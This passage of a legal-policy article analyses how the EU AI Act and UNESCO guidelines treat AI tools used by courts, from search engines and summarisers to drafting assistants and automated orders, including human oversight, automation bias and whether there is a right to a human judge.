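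The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), based on a survey conducted with the legal research company Jus Mundi, reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not. The title attributes this trust to experience, but people who already trusted AI may have been readier to use it. The survey also covers professionals rather than the parties who have to pay the award. It would be more useful to ask the parties, especially those who lost, after their cases have ended.

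## How the EU AI Act draws the line

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sorts AI systems by their intended purpose and places many tools for judges in its high-risk category. The company or public body that develops a high-risk system is its "provider" and must meet duties on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight before putting the system on the EU market. A court that uses the system is its "deployer" and has fewer duties. A court that builds its own drafting tool has both roles.

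These duties do not apply to courts yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them for judicial tools until 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of those standards had appeared by October 2026 (the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) keeps a running timeline).

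Systems already in use before December 2027 are generally exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change, and draft guidelines from the European Commission give the deadline as 2 August 2030. If that date stands, a court that installs a drafting tool in November 2027 could use it for almost three years before the duties apply.

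### What the text covers

Point 8(a) of the Act's Annex III covers AI systems meant to help courts in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and in applying that law to a case. It also covers similar tools for settling disputes out of court. Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, gives the risk of bias, error and opacity as the reason. The recital excludes administrative tasks that do not affect individual cases, such as removing names from judgments, and states that final decision-making must remain "a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create legal duties.

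Point 8(a) joins interpreting the law and applying it with an "and". Read literally, it covers only tools that help with both, so a research tool that never touches the facts of a case would not be covered. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), either activity is enough. But the draft is stricter about the "and" in "researching and interpreting", since a tool that retrieves documents without interpreting them falls outside point 8(a). This result is sensible, though it is not an obvious reading of the sentence. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, there is no formal timetable for the final guidelines. Even the final version will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

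A provider can exempt a system that falls under point 8(a) if it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3):

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing documents in fixed folders
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects departures from earlier decision patterns, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review
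- it prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing the file

The provider makes this assessment itself, under the supervision of national authorities. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, as a risk score does.

The third condition would probably not cover deviation warnings like those China's top court encourages. If the software flags a draft sentence before the judge has finalized it, there is no completed assessment to compare. If managers also use the warnings to evaluate judges, the software may be profiling them.

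Human review does not change a system's class. The European Commission warns that a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". A court therefore cannot treat a drafting tool as harmless just because a judge signs every draft.

### Five tools under the Act

The draft guidelines give fairly clear answers for three of the five tools below. The search engine and the summariser are harder.

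| Tool | Likely class | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Case-law search engine | Not high-risk | It selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case |
| Summariser | High-risk for the parties' arguments, exempt for published rulings | How far it selects and interprets |
| Drafting assistant | High-risk | It only rewords reasons the judge has written |
| Language editor | Exempt | It changes the content |
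| System that issues orders | High-risk | It applies fixed rules and may not count as AI |

If the judge in the deposit claim types "carpet stain deposit deduction" into a database, she is using a search engine. If she uploads the case file and the software picks out the worktop ruling and suggests how it applies, the software is high-risk, with no exemption. China's similar-case search would be close to the second kind because it compares the facts of cases.

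The European Commission's draft exempts natural-language search in a public case-law database but counts choosing precedents from the "presented facts" as high-risk. Many newer tools fall between the two. A judge might describe a dispute over an unsigned inventory in two sentences, and the software might look for rulings with a similar meaning. Those sentences are a search query that also presents facts. The draft also denies the exemption for narrow procedural tasks to tools that score or rank material for a human assessment, although every search engine ranks its results. A provider could answer that matching a query differs from judging what is useful, but the distinction makes little difference to a judge who reads only the first ten results.

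Summaries of published rulings are exempt when they form part of such a database. But a tool that identifies the relevant legal aspects of its sources and summarises them is likely to be high-risk, and a transcription tool may become high-risk if it also selects the key arguments. By that reasoning, a tool that summarised the parties' submissions for an EU court, as one did for Christopher McNall in his British tax case, would probably be high-risk.

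The draft places software that reconstructs events from the evidence outside point 8(a), as long as it does not analyse or evaluate that evidence, so a timeline would not be covered. This exclusion is hard to defend, because to build a timeline of the tenancy, the software has to determine whether a message mentioning "the mark by the window" is an event worth including. If it leaves the message out, the judge misses that fact, just as she would if a summary omitted it.

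Drafting is the clearest case. The draft guidelines list systems that generate judgments or parts of them, particularly the reasons and the decision. Even if the judge decides first, as in Shenzhen, a provider probably could not claim an exemption on the ground that the software merely improves a completed human decision. The exemption is for refining a result that already exists, and reasons the judge never wrote are new. The claim would be stronger if the judge had dictated full reasons and the software only put them in order.

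The Commission is more lenient towards a tool that compares the judge's draft with the file and lists factual questions the draft has not addressed. In the deposit claim, such a tool could point out that the draft never mentions the tenant's message. It would lose the exemption if it suggested what the message proves. The leniency seems right, because the tool can reveal omissions and the judge must write her own reasons before using it.

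A language editor is exempt from high-risk classification because it is meant to leave the content unchanged. It can still change the meaning by mistake. For example, if it cuts "is said to" from a sentence reporting a landlord's claim about a carpet, the claim becomes a finding. One such error would not make the editor high-risk, because the classification depends on the provider's intended purpose.

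Systems that generate small-claims decisions or orders to pay undisputed debts are high-risk, with no exemption. But the Act covers only AI, which it defines as software that infers how to produce its output. A recital excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A program that issues a payment order whenever the debtor misses the deadline to object could therefore fall outside the Act, and so might a bail score that a clerk can add up by hand.

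The Act does not ban a use by classifying it as high-risk. It lists banned practices separately, and deciding court cases by machine is not one of them.

### Why the Act's line is not the three-level line

The Act's main distinction is between retrieving sources and interpreting them, which splits research assistance into two classes. A tool that identifies which precedents fit the tenant's case is in the same class as one that writes the judgment or issues the order. The search engine and the language editor are exempt, even though the language editor writes part of the final text.

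This is reasonable for a law about products. An authority has to classify a drafting tool before anyone uses it, so it cannot know whether a particular judge will check the draft against the case file or sign it because it looks plausible. The distinction between research assistance, drafting and deciding depends partly on which of these the judge does. The Act does require oversight to match a system's risks and autonomy, so two high-risk tools need not have identical safeguards.

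Combining tools can also change their class. Software that only extracts facts and groups similar claims could be exempt from the high-risk class because its work is preparatory. If it also finds earlier decisions and suggests text for the new one, the European Commission treats the whole combination as high-risk. This prevents providers from avoiding that class by splitting a drafting tool into harmless-looking parts. But the exemption for sorting may be too broad, because sorting can determine how closely a busy judge reads a file, regardless of who writes the judgment.

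Whether point 8(a) applies also depends on who uses the system. It covers experts whom the court appoints and instructs, but not the parties or their lawyers. If a lawyer uses AI to write a proposed order and the judge signs it, the text becomes part of the judgment even though point 8(a) does not regulate the system that produced it.

### When a judge uses a general chatbot

According to CEPEJ's survey, off-the-shelf products are common in European courts that use generative AI. Whether a general chatbot is high-risk depends on how its provider presents it in instructions, contracts and advertising.

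Under the general principles of the draft guidelines, a chatbot advertised for almost any task has a purpose that includes high-risk uses, unless the provider consistently excludes them. The European Commission adds that an exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. A company that does not mention courts could therefore have to meet the high-risk duties for its chatbot, so it has a strong reason to exclude judicial work clearly.

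Suppose it has done so, and the judge uploads the deposit file anyway. Under Article 25, a deployer who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This rule could reasonably apply to a court administration that tells all its judges to draft with the chatbot. It fits a single judge badly, because she would have to supply technical documentation for a model she cannot inspect. But if she has merely misused the product, perhaps nobody has high-risk duties for her draft.

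The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. For now, the Act might regulate a court's own carefully tested drafting tool more heavily than a judge's private use of a chatbot. National guidance that limits judges to approved tools addresses this problem more directly than the Act does.

### Oversight and automation bias

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the article names.

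Awareness of automation bias helps little when a judge has eight minutes per decision, because she may know that people trust drafts too much and still have no time to open the attachments. A provider can add a warning or link each factual sentence to its source, but it does not control her caseload. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Under Article 26, the court must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could arguably include enough time, but this is not explicit in the article.

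Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output of a judicial tool. It requires such approval only for certain biometric identification systems, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A system that issues orders could conceivably satisfy Article 14 if a supervisor could monitor and override it, even if no judge read each order. Recital 61 reserves the final decision for humans, which is an argument against that reading.

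### What the parties would learn

Under the Act, European parties could learn more about a court's use of AI than most judges now tell them. Article 26 requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system from Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. Unlike McNall's disclosure, this would be mandatory. The tenant should therefore learn that the court used a drafting assistant, but probably wouldn't be told if it used a search engine.

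She could then ask for an explanation under Article 86. RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* lists three conditions: the decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system, have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and, in her view, harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. The court would have to clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

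A judgment already contains the main elements of the decision, so an explanation is useful mainly for describing the system's role. The tenant would know where to look for an error if she were told "the software proposed the finding about the carpet, and the judge compared it with the inventory", but would learn almost nothing from "the software assisted with drafting". Article 86 does not expressly entitle her to the original draft, and a judge might resist giving a detailed answer by citing the secrecy of deliberations, as Chubut's highest court did in Argentina.

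It is slightly unclear when this right starts to apply. According to Legal 500, the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which include the classification rules and the duty to inform. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so a party could argue that it has applied since August 2026. That argument looks weak while the rule that makes a judicial tool high-risk is not yet in force.

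### Is there a right to a human judge?

No European treaty or EU law expressly guarantees a human judge. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people the right to a fair hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law", and Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives a similar right. When the Convention was written in 1950, nobody had a reason to specify that the tribunal be human.

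There is a good argument that they assumed it. In a 2020 case about the appointment of an Icelandic judge, the European Court of Human Rights held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit, which includes moral integrity as well as technical competence. It is difficult to see how software could have moral integrity. But the case concerned political interference in appointments, so it supports the argument only indirectly.

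Even if the argument succeeds, it may not guarantee that a human decides at the first stage. The Strasbourg court has long accepted that a body other than a tribunal may decide first, as long as the person can then take the dispute to a court with full power to reconsider it. An automated order for €300 might be acceptable on that basis if the tenant could easily get a new hearing before a judge. An appeal limited to points of law would be a much weaker justification, because her case depends on a fact.

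Data-protection law comes closer to an explicit right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, including one for decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A parliament could therefore try to introduce automatic small-claims judgments by statute. A separate directive sets similar limits in criminal matters.

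A 2023 ruling makes it less certain that the word "solely" excludes any draft that a judge signs. In a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that supplied credit scores to lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By analogy, a draft that judges habitually sign without checking could count as the real decision. The tenant would have trouble proving that habit. She would also have to persuade another judge, because data-protection authorities are not allowed to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity.

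Consumers who settle disputes out of court may soon have a clearer right to human review than people who go to court. The European Commission notes that 2025 amendments to the EU's rules on consumer dispute resolution require that the parties know about automated decision-making and can ask for a human to review the outcome. These safeguards also cover software too simple to count as AI. In commercial arbitration, a tool like the American AI arbitrator would be high-risk under the AI Act if it produced binding awards in the EU, but the Act does not give the losing side the right to a new decision by a human.

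### What UNESCO asks of courts and judges

In December 2025, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published non-binding guidelines for courts that set out fifteen principles. Their advantage over the AI Act is that they address judges directly, including judges who use chatbots that their makers did not intend for courts.

UNESCO asks courts, as organisations, to confirm that a tool is suitable and assess its effects on human rights before adopting it, and to keep it under review afterwards. It asks individual judges to understand a tool's limits, check its output and remain responsible for the decision. Much of this overlaps with the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but UNESCO's guidance applies regardless of how a provider describes its product.

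The guidelines also include separate advice on generative AI, which matters most for drafting. UNESCO asks judges to verify generated text, be open about using it and not let it replace their own legal reasoning. That last request covers the judge who chooses €900 herself and then accepts whatever reasons the software writes. Under the AI Act, her tool would be high-risk whether she rewrote the reasons from scratch or changed nothing. Whether she meets UNESCO's request depends on what she does with the draft, but she faces no penalty for ignoring it unless her own country's rules provide one.
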